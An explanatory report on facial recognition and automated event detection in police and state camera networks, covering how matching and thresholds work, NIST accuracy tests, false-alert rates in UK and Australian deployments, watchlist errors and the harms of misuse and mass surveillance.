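# Facial recognition and automated event detection in state camera networks: errors, harms and oversight

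## What large camera networks do automatically

A state camera network is a set of cameras that police forces, city councils or other public bodies run in streets, stations and other public places. London's Metropolitan Police set up temporary cameras in Trafalgar Square in the 1960s, according to the UK Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). For decades afterwards, a camera helped only if someone watched its screen or played back its tape. Some of that work is now automated. Some programs compare faces in the footage with photographs of people the police want to find, and others look for events such as a crowd forming, a fire starting or a person falling.

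Authorities turned to software partly because they had more footage than their staff could watch. In France, local authorities buy most of the public cameras, and a growing number of towns staff a control room where employees watch the screens. The interior ministry counted 903 such rooms in 2019. By then, there was far more footage than those employees could view and analyse. The *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion from the French national human rights commission (CNCDH), finds that everyone agrees on this. Promoters of automatic analysis present it as the way to close that gap.

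### From the camera to the officer

When a woman walks past a police van with live facial recognition cameras on an English high street, the software first finds her face in the video. It then converts her face into a template, a list of numbers that describes her features. It compares this template with those of everyone on a watchlist, the set of people the police are looking for in that operation, and gives each pair a similarity score. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes these steps in a 2026 briefing and lists NEC, Cognitec and Idemia among the private companies that supply the software to UK forces.

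Besides fugitives, a watchlist can include people under football banning orders, suspected stalkers and terrorists, and missing people at particular risk, according to the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025).

The similarity score measures how alike two templates are. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the two pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on how many people walk past, how many of them resemble someone on the list, and whether the wanted person is nearby.

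The police set a threshold, and the system reports a possible match when a score reaches it. Some UK live systems use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting, a pair that scores 0.63 sends an alert to officers near the camera, but a pair that scores 0.58 does not. After an alert, one of the officers looks at the woman and decides whether to speak to her. The officer must still form reasonable grounds for an arrest, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). If no score reaches the threshold, the system deletes her biometric data at once, and the police destroy the watchlist after the operation.

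The system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a reported match between two different people. In live use, it produces a false alert, which may lead an officer to stop the wrong person. A false negative is a missed match, where someone on the watchlist walks past without triggering an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Event detection software can make the same kinds of error, such as reporting a fire that never started or missing a real one.

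To search with a stored picture, a detective submits a still of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera or a witness's phone, as the probe image. The software compares it with photographs that police took of people on arrest, most often those in the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share. It returns a candidate list of the most similar faces. A trained operator examines them by eye and passes any match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to weigh it with the rest of the evidence. Because the probe image shows one person, most of the people on a long candidate list must be innocent lookalikes, even when the search has worked.

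The organisations that own and run each stage vary. For the Police National Database, the Home Office bought the matching algorithm from Cognitec, whose software is assessed in the official test summary *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. Police staff run the searches and police officers make the arrests. In a French town, the municipality may own the cameras and employ the people who watch the screens, while a private firm designs the software. The CNCDH objects that these firms mostly choose the images used to train the software, and so help to decide what counts as abnormal behaviour in a public street. The division is also shifting in London, where Hammersmith and Fulham Council recently approved plans to add facial recognition to parts of its own camera network, as the journalist Wilding (2026) reported in *The rise of facial recognition policing*.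 When something goes wrong, the fault may lie with a supplier, a council employee or a police officer, and a different body may answer for each.

### Searching for faces, events and objects

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Most UK deployments use vans, but the Metropolitan Police ran a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026 (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition.

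Police use retrospective facial recognition after an incident, starting from the candidate list described above. South Wales Police used it on images from a bus and other cameras after a man followed a woman off the bus and attacked her. Officers arrested him within 48 hours, and a court later jailed him for life. All UK forces can make these searches, which are the only form of facial recognition that police use in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

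In operator-initiated facial recognition, a police officer who is already dealing with someone face to face photographs them with a mobile app. The app compares the photograph with police images, so the officer can check the person's identity without arresting them. South Wales and Gwent police use the app, and the Metropolitan Police is trying it out. In one case, South Wales officers stopped a 15-year-old who they believed was missing and who refused to give his name. The app identified him, and the officers took him to safety.

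Event detection flags what happens in a scene without identifying anyone. The Chinese manufacturers Hikvision and Huawei now sell cameras that send an alert when a crowd forms, a car moves erratically or someone on a bridge behaves as if suicidal, according to *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, The Decoder's summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Britain's Home Office gives a similar example, in which software watches a known suicide spot and alerts a police station when someone paces there repeatedly. It classes such tools as "inferential" because they infer a person's state or intentions from body movements.

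Camera networks can search for objects such as clothing and vehicles. Police with the newest Hikvision cameras can type a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and receive the matching clips. The Home Office describes police searching hundreds of hours of high-street footage for a jacket of a certain colour and style to retrace a suspect's route. Vehicles can be found by their number plates, often in real time. Some cameras in China read plates so that police can follow a car as it moves, according to The Star's *From beaches to ski slopes, photos show how cameras keep watch* (2025). Wilding revealed in December 2025 that British police also have an AI tool that analyses plate-reader records to pick out "suspicious" journeys.

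An object search doesn't identify anyone by itself, but it can lead to a name if another camera clearly captures the face of the person wearing the same jacket, or if a number plate is traced to its registered owner. The distinction between identifying people and describing a scene is therefore less clear in practice than in a list of products. The UK government's consultation asked the public whether a new law on facial recognition should also cover object searches and inferential tools.

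### How large the networks are

China has the largest camera network in the world, but nobody has published a full count of its cameras, and estimates differ by 100 million. *The party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian think tank ASPI, is the source of an estimate of up to 600 million, or about three cameras for every seven people, according to KION, a broadcaster that carried CNN's account of the study. *Is China's facial recognition data for sale?* (Laszczak, 2025), a report by the German broadcaster DW, gives a figure of over 700 million. Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities* also uses 700 million and traces it to the market research firm IHS Markit, which suggested that the world would have around a billion cameras from 2021 onward. A market forecast that old is a weak basis for a current total.

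Comparitech, a consumer technology website, divides the estimated 700 million cameras by China's population to get about 494 cameras per 1,000 people. At that rate, a city of ten million would have nearly five million cameras, though a city's own count could differ. France had far fewer, with an estimated 90,000 public cameras in 2024. These totals don't show how many cameras feed facial recognition or event detection, so they are a poor guide to how much automatic analysis takes place.

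England and Wales publish better figures for what the software does. Live facial recognition scanned 4.6 million faces there in 2024, according to POST. Wilding gives 4.7 million for the same year and 8.6 million for 2025, an increase of more than four fifths. The consultancy Leapwise counted 613 live deployments between 2015 and late September 2025, 463 of them in 2024 and 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). A commuter who passes the cameras on several days is counted several times in the face totals. Because the system deletes the data of everyone who does not match, the police cannot work out how many different people they have scanned.

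Retrospective searches have also grown, from 3,360 on the Police National Database in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021. Police made 85,000 in 2022, after an upgrade to the algorithm, and POST gives 252,798 for 2024. HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reports 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, the newest official figure. Of those searches, 74% returned at least one possible match. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, repeats these figures and rightly notes that they do not show how many of the faces belonged to the right person. The Home Office's figure of over 25,000 searches a month would come to slightly more than 300,000 a year, so the official sources roughly agree.

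POST puts the database's size at over 16.5 million facial records, and Wilding puts it at more than 19 million custody images. On either figure, a single search compares one face with those of millions of people unconnected with the crime.

### Three kinds of harm

The most obvious harm comes from errors. A false alert can lead officers to stop and question someone who has done nothing wrong. A missed match lets a dangerous person go undetected, and a missed fall may leave an injured person without help. Independent tests can measure these errors, and better software or a different threshold can reduce them, but no setting eliminates both false alerts and misses.

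Facial recognition can cause harm through misuse even when the software works as designed. It produces a ranked list of lookalikes, which an investigator may mistake for an identification. In its 2026 inspection of retrospective searches, HMICFRS found that some investigators did not know the results were "intelligence rather than evidence", according to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*'s coverage. Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. More accurate software would not fix these failures, which lie in training, record-keeping and supervision.

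Error and misuse often occur together. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him in a cell for ten hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. Facial recognition had suggested him as a possible suspect, and officers arrested him after comparing the images themselves. His photograph was in the database only because police had arrested him in 2021, after he was attacked, and had kept the picture when they released him without charge.

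Camera networks can do harm even when they make no mistakes, for example by correctly identifying a protester, a journalist or a member of a minority whom the state wants to control. ASPI describes the Chinese Communist Party using AI to strengthen surveillance and to suppress dissent before it spreads. Greater accuracy makes this harm worse, and the only protection is to limit what the state may look for and to have courts or regulators that can enforce those limits. Democracies face a milder form of the same problem. The CNCDH argues that each use needs its own assessment, because software that detects the start of a fire threatens liberty far less than software that automatically follows a person from camera to camera. Wilding imagines fixed cameras in every public space, checked against a list of everyone wanted for anything, including unpaid parking tickets and expired visas. Even without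 errors, such a system would repeatedly check every citizen without prior suspicion.

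## How a face becomes a match score

Before facial recognition software turns a face into a template, it straightens the face and checks the quality of the picture. Suppliers keep how their products work secret, but researchers publish programs that work in much the same way. Outsiders know about the software's errors mainly from experiments with these open programs and from tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that runs companies' algorithms on photographs it does not share with them.

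### From pixels to a template

A detector searches the picture for faces and marks the position of each one, along with landmarks such as the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. The alignment step then rotates and resizes the face so the eyes always fall in the same place. This corrects a tilted head, but it cannot restore a cheek that was hidden from the camera.

Many systems next check whether the face is large, sharp and frontal enough to use. A passport gate can prompt a traveller to look up and try again, while software for a street camera can't but can pick the best of many video frames. The check matters because the next stage produces a template from whatever image it receives. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) stopped an open program from rejecting bad pictures, and the program computed templates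 even for images in which the detector had found no face.

A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, converts the pixels of the aligned face into the template, which commonly has 512 numbers. No single number represents nose length or eye colour. The template is useful only for comparison with others from the same network.

Developers train the network on a large collection of photographs labelled by person. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) used networks trained on about four million images. If each template is pictured as an arrow, the training program keeps a reference arrow for every person in the collection. For each photograph, it computes the template and adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the template turns towards that person's arrow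 and away from everyone else's. ArcFace, the training method behind the program that Cuellar and colleagues tested, deliberately makes this harder. It adds a fixed angle, or margin, to the gap between a template and its own person's arrow, so the network must group one person's templates more tightly than it needs to for telling people apart. After millions of corrections, the network can also distinguish people who were never in the collection.

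Chance has some influence on the result. Pangelinan and colleagues compared ten networks with the same design and training pictures but different random starting weights. When the man in a clear mugshot was in the database, all ten almost always ranked him first. When he was absent, the ten networks returned about four different lookalikes between them on average. But in 6% to 8% of those searches, all ten ranked the same wrong man first.

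### What the score measures

A common way to compare two templates is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of arrow a, which is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Suppose templates had only three numbers. A passer-by has the template (3, 4, 0), and the watchlist contains Ann, with (0, 4, 3), and Beth, with (4, 0, 3). Each arrow has a length of 5, so the divisor for both scores is 5 × 5 = 25. Ann's score is (3×0 + 4×4 + 0×3) ÷ 25 = 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64. Beth's is (3×4 + 4×0 + 0×3) ÷ 25 = 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48. At a threshold of 0.6, the system reports a possible match with Ann but not with Beth.

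The 0.64 describes an angle of about 50 degrees, not a probability. To turn it into a chance that the passer-by is Ann, the police would need to know how much more often the algorithm gives that score to two pictures of the same person than to pictures of two different people. They would also need to know how likely it was, before the comparison, that the passer-by was Ann. Suppose the score is a thousand times more common for pictures of the same person. If the odds beforehand were 1 to 10,000, they rise to 1,000 to 10,000, a chance of about 9%. If other evidence had already put the chance at 50%, the same score would raise it to 99.9%.

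Suppliers also use different scales, as Grother showed in *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk on NIST's tests. He ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. Paravision's 2025 algorithm gave 0.4118, a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high on it. NEC's 2014 algorithm gave a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match, because about one in 500 pairs of different people reach that score. Idemia's 2024 algorithm gave 6,803.72. A threshold of 0.6 is therefore meaningful only for a particular version of a particular product, and a police force that updates its software has to work out the threshold again.

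### NIST's results on good photographs

In NIST's identification test, each algorithm searches for a face in a database, or gallery, of up to 12 million people. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return a match. Without a threshold, the second rate is always 100%, because the software lists the nearest faces it has even when the person is absent. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), a study of this problem, describes it as central to searching face databases, since an investigator usually can't know whether the suspect is in the gallery.

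In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in the newest ranking on every type of police mugshot, including the gallery of 12 million, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives ranks but no error rates, so the best available figures are older. In August 2025 the Denver company ROC led the Western suppliers in matching photographs from immigration lanes and kiosks with 1.6 million faces. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* puts ROC's miss rate just below "0.001 percent", but this looks like a proportion misprinted as a percentage, which would make it just below 0.1%. The leaders therefore miss roughly one person in a thousand on good photographs.

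NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) found that the best algorithms failed in fewer than 0.2% of searches with good portraits among 12 million people. For at least 10% of images, though, the right person's score was too weak to stand out from the wrong people's scores, so a human had to decide. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) put that share at 5% or more. Small changes in the error rate since then are hard to interpret, partly because NIST closed its face tests until 8 September 2025 to bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025).

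Video of people who are not posing better represents what street cameras record. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) tested 31 algorithms from 11 developers and compared the best of them with the best from 2015 on the same footage. Each miss rate below is for a threshold that allows the stated number of false positives.

| Footage | People in gallery | False positives | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
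|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The improvement is large, but a miss rate of one in 20 on the concourse is still many times the rate on mugshots. That figure is also rough, because the footage included only 50 actors. The arena result came with 200 false positives in a gallery of 480 people, which few police forces would accept. Journalists' video remains the hardest because the people in it often turn far from the camera and their gallery pictures are uncontrolled too.

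### What street cameras do to accuracy

Distance and blur remove detail that the template depends on. Pangelinan and colleagues measured the effect with AdaFace, an open algorithm suited to poor images. They searched for 2,123 men in a gallery of about 13,000 and set the threshold at 0.495, where misses and false matches were equally rare on clear mugshots. At that setting, the software accepted 99.8% of the men who were in the gallery. After the researchers moderately blurred the pictures or shrank them to 18 by 18 pixels, it accepted 33%. At 14 by 14 pixels, with about five pixels between the eyes, it accepted 0.9%.

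A lower threshold recovers many of these men but also produces more false matches. For the smallest pictures, the best setting was 0.322. At that setting, the software accepted 64% of the men in the gallery, but also 35% of those who were not in it. Among men who were in the gallery, 16% to 34% of the accepted matches were to the wrong person, depending on the gallery. No single threshold suits a camera that records some people close up and others across the road.

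Pangelinan and colleagues suggest accepting a match only when all ten of their networks name the same person. With the smallest pictures, this rule found only a third of the men in the gallery, but it named the right man at least 97% of the time and wrongly accepted fewer than 2% of the men who were not in it. The experiment used artificially degraded pictures, a small gallery and only Black men, so the exact percentages will not hold for real street footage, where poor light, odd angles and blur occur together.

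Researchers disagree about whether bad pictures also cause more false matches. Cuellar and colleagues degraded computer-generated faces and found that false positives were most common near the original quality. They suggest that blur lowers the scores of lookalikes as well as true matches. But their gallery held only 167 faces, so it probably contained few lookalikes. Grother, by contrast, warns that a face of 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a stranger's, because the neural network wasn't designed for such pictures. He recommends not giving the network such pictures at all. The effect may depend on the algorithm, so a police force can't assume that a poor image will simply produce no match.

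In the experiment by Cuellar and colleagues, low contrast and excessive brightness raised false positives, while blur and low resolution increased misses the most.

Cameras on poles view people from above, and people rarely look at them. Grother describes a "capture envelope" within which face recognition should work, and his example allows a head to turn or nod by only five degrees. Beyond it, both misses and false matches increase as the head turns. The best algorithms now cope with much larger angles. ROC (2024) reported that several of them ranked the right person first in about 95% of searches between frontal and side-view mugshots, in a database of 1.6 million. Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found him from a 2014 picture in full profile, but a search with another picture of him did not place him in the top 50.

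Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres with a long lens and cooperative subjects, even when warm air distorted the image. Accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. Ordinary street cameras reach their limit at much shorter distances because their wide view leaves few pixels for each face.

Masks and other coverings hide facial features, and a sharper image cannot recover them. *FaceMoE* (2026), which presents a network built for low-resolution faces, reports that the network's accuracy dropped significantly when something covered the eyes, nose or mouth. Severe blur also reduced accuracy substantially.

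Even a perfect street image can fail to match an old reference photograph. Grother reports results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm that searched photographs of 1.6 million people taken on arrival by air. When the reference photograph showed a young teenager and the new one was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. It did best with people aged 30 to 60, and some rival algorithms were much better overall. This matters for police databases because POST lists old and low-resolution custody photographs among the images that facial recognition handles poorly.

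### Why a top ranking does not predict results on a street

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warns against reading too much into its low error rates, which it attributes to "mostly excellent" mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The most accurate algorithm also varies with the type of picture. For the February 2023 results, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* lists Idemia first on mugshots in the 12-million gallery, with 99.88% matched correctly. CloudWalk led on side views, SenseTime on webcam pictures and NEC on mugshots at least 12 years old. A city that buys the overall leader could therefore get an algorithm poorly suited to its cameras.

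The police may not use the same software that was tested. NIST's earlier video test evaluated research prototypes that might not have been on sale, according to *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*. Grother also names the continued use of old algorithms as a risk, because accuracy has improved so much that a contract signed years ago can leave a police force with much less accurate software than is now available.

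A facial recognition system's error rates depend on more than its algorithm. Two police forces could install the same version and get different miss rates because one parks a van beside a narrow, well-lit pavement and the other mounts a camera high above a dark square. Their watchlist photographs may differ in age and quality, and the people who pass may differ in age, sex and race, all of which affect error rates. To learn how often the software will fail in the square, the second force has to test it there, with its own cameras, photographs and threshold.

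## Thresholds, watchlists and the number of false alerts

Raising a live system's match threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people on the watchlist, because pictures of two different people sometimes score higher than two pictures of the same person.

The figures below are invented to show the pattern for a case in which a million people pass a camera and 100 of them are on the watchlist. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

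| Threshold | Listed people found | Listed people missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 92 | 8 | 300 | 23% |
| 0.64 | 80 | 20 | 4 | 95% |
| 0.70 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 100% |

Raising the threshold from 0.58 to 0.64 makes the system miss 12 more people on the watchlist but prevents 296 false alerts. Raising it further to 0.70 misses another 25 people and prevents only four more false alerts. The right setting depends on who is on the list. A police force looking for a kidnapper might accept hundreds of false alerts, but one looking for people who missed a court date should not.

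Official guidance in England and Wales leans towards fewer false alerts. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) warns forces and suppliers not to focus too closely on finding everyone on a watchlist, because that could produce too many false alerts to manage. The Metropolitan Police and British Transport Police, which covers the railways, both use a threshold of 0.64. POST gives 0.6 for the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 deployments, which may be rounded.

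### Calculating the expected number

The software compares each passer-by with every face on the watchlist, so a list of 10,000 people gives each stranger 10,000 chances to resemble someone. Call the size of the list W, and the chance that two different people score at or above the threshold f, the false match rate per comparison. A stranger then has a chance of 1 − (1 − f)^W of setting off a false alert. When W × f is far below 1, this is almost exactly W × f. For N faces scanned:

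expected false alerts ≈ N × W × f

The London Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October. In total, the system scanned about 4.65 million faces and produced 2,880 alerts, 17 of them confirmed false, with an average watchlist of about 17,800. That makes about 83 billion comparisons, so f is about one false alert per five billion comparisons. Even at that rate, the system flagged an innocent person every two or three weeks on average.

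The formula assumes that almost nobody in the crowd is on the list, that each listed person has one photograph, and that the camera makes one comparison per person per pass. It also treats f as a fixed average, though f changes with the software, the light and the mix of people in the street. The average holds even if the errors are not independent, but if they cluster, the same few lookalikes receive most of the false alerts.

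Essex Police's results show why one force can't use another's value of f. Essex made 383,356 scans with software from Corsight AI and Digital Barriers, against lists that held 1,322 people in total, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). With London's f, the formula predicts about 0.1 false alerts, but Essex had one. That could mean a higher error rate per comparison or bad luck, and one false alert isn't enough to tell which.

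Precision also depends on how many listed people are in the crowd. Let p be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist and t the true positive identification rate, the share of them that the system finds. Then:

precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts ≈ (p × t) ÷ (p × t + W × f)

Precision does not depend on the crowd size, N, as long as the share of people on the watchlist stays the same. Doubling the crowd then doubles both correct and false alerts. If that share falls, precision falls too, even though the software is no worse.

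### Errors per face and errors per alert

The Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces in the year to September 2025. The system produced 2,077 alerts. Ten were false, and eight of those were for Black people. That is 3.2 false alerts per million faces scanned, which the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives as 0.0003%. As a share of alerts, it is 0.5%, or one in 208.

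For a passer-by who is not on the watchlist, the false alert rate per face gives the risk of being wrongly flagged when walking past the cameras. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, because the person flagged could be either a listed person or a lookalike. Both rates were low in London because correct alerts were common, at about 657 per million faces. Precision was therefore 657 ÷ (657 + 3.2), or 99.5%. If listed people had been a thousand times rarer in the crowd, precision would have been about 17% with the same software and threshold.

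By June 2026, British Transport Police cameras at busy London stations had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is about three false alerts per million faces, much the same as in the rest of London. But at the Metropolitan Police's rate of correct alerts, the same number of faces would also have produced about 217 correct ones.

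The most likely reason is the watchlist, which British Transport Police limited to people whom the force itself was looking for and whose custody photographs it held. Its policy describes typical lists of several hundred to a few thousand people, far fewer than London's. A shorter list should also reduce false alerts. With 2,000 names and London's value of f, the formula predicts about 0.14 false alerts, which gives the force roughly a one in eight chance of seeing at least one. The close agreement with London's rate per face is therefore partly a coincidence. One false alert in 330,000 faces is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1 to 17 per million.

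The trial moved into Underground stations in August and will run until November (Police Professional, *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground*, 2026). By late September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. It still had one false match and no arrests resulting directly from facial recognition (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026).

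The error rate per face scanned is easily confused with the error rate per alert. British Transport Police tells the public that, in the Metropolitan Police's experience, about one in 230,000 "recognitions" was incorrect. That figure makes sense only as a rate per face scanned, though most readers would take a recognition to be an alert. The rate per alert was about a thousand times higher.

The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives the results of a trial that ended on 31 October 2026, after 100 deployments at 43 locations. The police scanned 1,380,882 faces and received 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect, which they report as an error rate of 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated this rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*. The nine errors are 0.00065%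 of the faces scanned, but 3.1% of the alerts.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to mid-October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,880 | 17 | 3.7 | 0.6% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 6.5 | 3.1% |
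| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | about 3 | 100% |

Western Australia's false alert rate per face is about twice London's, though with so few errors the gap could be chance. The share of its alerts that were wrong is about six times London's, mainly because the cameras found people on the watchlist less often, about 205 times per million faces. Alert rates also vary with the crowd within a single trial. At the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, the system gave 67 alerts per million faces, compared with about 239 at the other deployments. In London, a day outside Tottenham Court Road station in April produced 14 alerts from 55,970 faces, while a day at Lewisham's clock tower in May produced 15 from 7,158.

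All these rates are far below the College of Policing's guide figure, which allows false alerts for up to 0.1% of passers-by. At that rate, London would have had about 3,150 false alerts in the year to September 2025 instead of ten, and more false alerts than correct ones. A force could therefore meet the guideline even if most of the people it stopped had been wrongly identified.

The news site South West Londoner calculated from deployment records that false alerts in London fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure may rest on very few cases, since seven false alerts out of eight would give exactly 87.5%.

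On 19 November 2026 the Metropolitan Police website still listed the 2025 annual report as its latest, so the deployment table is the best source for 2026. Its face counts are estimates, and 15 of the 16 January figures from outside Croydon are exact multiples of 15, which suggests that staff scaled them up from shorter counts. One row gives the rate for one false alert in 12,308 faces as 0.00008%, when the correct figure is 0.008%. The table also lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. London's precision would still be high if all of these were wrong, because false alerts would then make up only 2.3% of all alerts.

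### Scanning 50 million faces a day

If each resident of a city of ten million passed five cameras a day, the camera network would scan 50 million faces daily. Police in England and Wales scanned 13.3 million faces between 2015 and September 2025, according to Jacques, and this network would exceed that total in under seven hours. At London's 2024–25 rate, it would generate about 160 false alerts a day, or 58,000 a year.

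With a watchlist ten times larger, the formula gives 1,600 false alerts a day. But the College of Policing advises that the size of the list affects the number of false alerts less than the number of faces scanned does. London's figures aren't enough to test this, because its lists in 2026 ranged only from 14,874 to 18,800 people, while the crowds ranged from 1,699 to 59,184 faces. The 1,600 is best treated as an estimate that applies if each added person is as likely as those already listed to resemble a stranger.

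How a longer list affects precision depends on whom the police add. Adding people who live nearby and often pass the cameras may increase correct alerts as fast as false ones, but adding people who left the city years ago increases only false alerts. To keep the total at 160 a day, the police would have to raise the threshold until f fell to a tenth of its old value, and would then miss more of the people they most wanted to find.

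A permanent network would also change who bears the errors, because fixed cameras scan the same commuters every day, while a van leaves a high street after about five hours. A woman who closely resembles someone on the watchlist might set off an alert each morning until that person comes off the list. The Metropolitan Police's pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon recorded only one false alert in 470,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, but those scans are less than a hundredth of the daily traffic imagined here.

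Correct alerts would not grow in the same way. Once police arrest a fugitive, that name should come off the list, but people who are not on it keep passing the cameras and can trigger false alerts. Unless new fugitives replaced the old ones, the share of alerts that are correct would fall. Registered offenders subject to court orders would stay on the list, and a network this large could alert police to the same person's lawful commute every day.

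### Who is on the watchlist

A live watchlist is a temporary copy of selected police records. Under the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), staff start with categories of people, such as those whom a court has ordered police to arrest, suspects in serious offences, people on bail, and people under orders that restrict sexual offenders or stalkers. The pilot did not include missing people. Staff then look for a reason to expect each person at the station, such as an address nearby, past offences on the railway or specific intelligence.

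Staff normally use a person's most recent custody photograph, and may add others if these would make the person easier to find. In exceptional circumstances, a commander can allow a CCTV still after weighing the urgency against the extra false alerts that a poor picture may cause. Staff must create the watchlist no more than 24 hours before the deployment, and the head of intelligence or a deputy must approve it.

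Other forces use watchlists of very different sizes. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records watchlists of roughly 2,700 to 9,400 people. On 6 January 2026 the Metropolitan Police searched for 16,843 people in Ilford, in east London, and 16,834 in Harrow, on the other side of the city. These two lists are so close in size that they probably came from one selection covering the whole of London, with little attention to who was likely to be in either place.

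Many people on these lists are not wanted for arrest. In July 2025, cameras in Lewisham picked out a man who was on the list because a court had banned him from using software that hid his browsing history. Officers found such software on his phone, and he went to prison for breaking the order. Half of Western Australia's 292 alerts were for registered sex offenders. In London, the year's 962 arrests were fewer than half the number of alerts, and Big Brother Watch told the BBC that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest (*No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, 2025).

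Errors in a watchlist can cause harm even when the software matches a face to the right photograph, because the information attached to the photograph may be wrong. If a court withdraws a warrant on Tuesday morning but the police compiled their list on Monday evening, a camera could correctly match the man's face with his photograph on Tuesday afternoon, and officers could stop someone they no longer have any reason to look for. A clerk might also have attached the photograph to the wrong record, or a suspect might have given his brother's name when police arrested him.

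Raising the threshold would not prevent stops caused by wrong watchlist records, because the passer-by's face does match the image. The 24-hour rule limits how old the watchlist copy can be, but it can't correct a record that was already wrong when it was copied. British Transport Police also requires staff to take reasonable steps to check that the image shows the right person. Rechecking the original record before anyone approaches the passer-by would catch some of the remaining errors, if someone had updated that record since it was copied.

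Deployment figures don't count these cases separately. A stop based on an expired warrant could appear in the Metropolitan Police's table as a true alert followed by no action. About 1,050 of the 2,880 alerts in 2026, more than a third, ended in no action. Many of these may have involved people who were obeying their court orders, but the table doesn't give the reason, so outsiders can't tell useful checks from stops that should never have happened.

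### Why missed people rarely appear in the figures

The system records false alerts but not misses, and officers often discover a false alert when they speak to the person. If a wanted man walks by and scores 0.61 against a threshold of 0.64, the system issues no alert and deletes his data, so nobody learns that he was there unless an officer happens to recognise him.

On 5 August 2026 the Metropolitan Police scanned 1,699 faces in Leytonstone without an alert. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist passed, or perhaps the system missed someone who did. The railway trial produced no correct alerts, which could likewise mean that the people on its watchlist were not in the stations or that the cameras could not recognise them. Station concourses are busy, and British Transport Police acknowledges that busier places may cause more misses as well as more false alerts.

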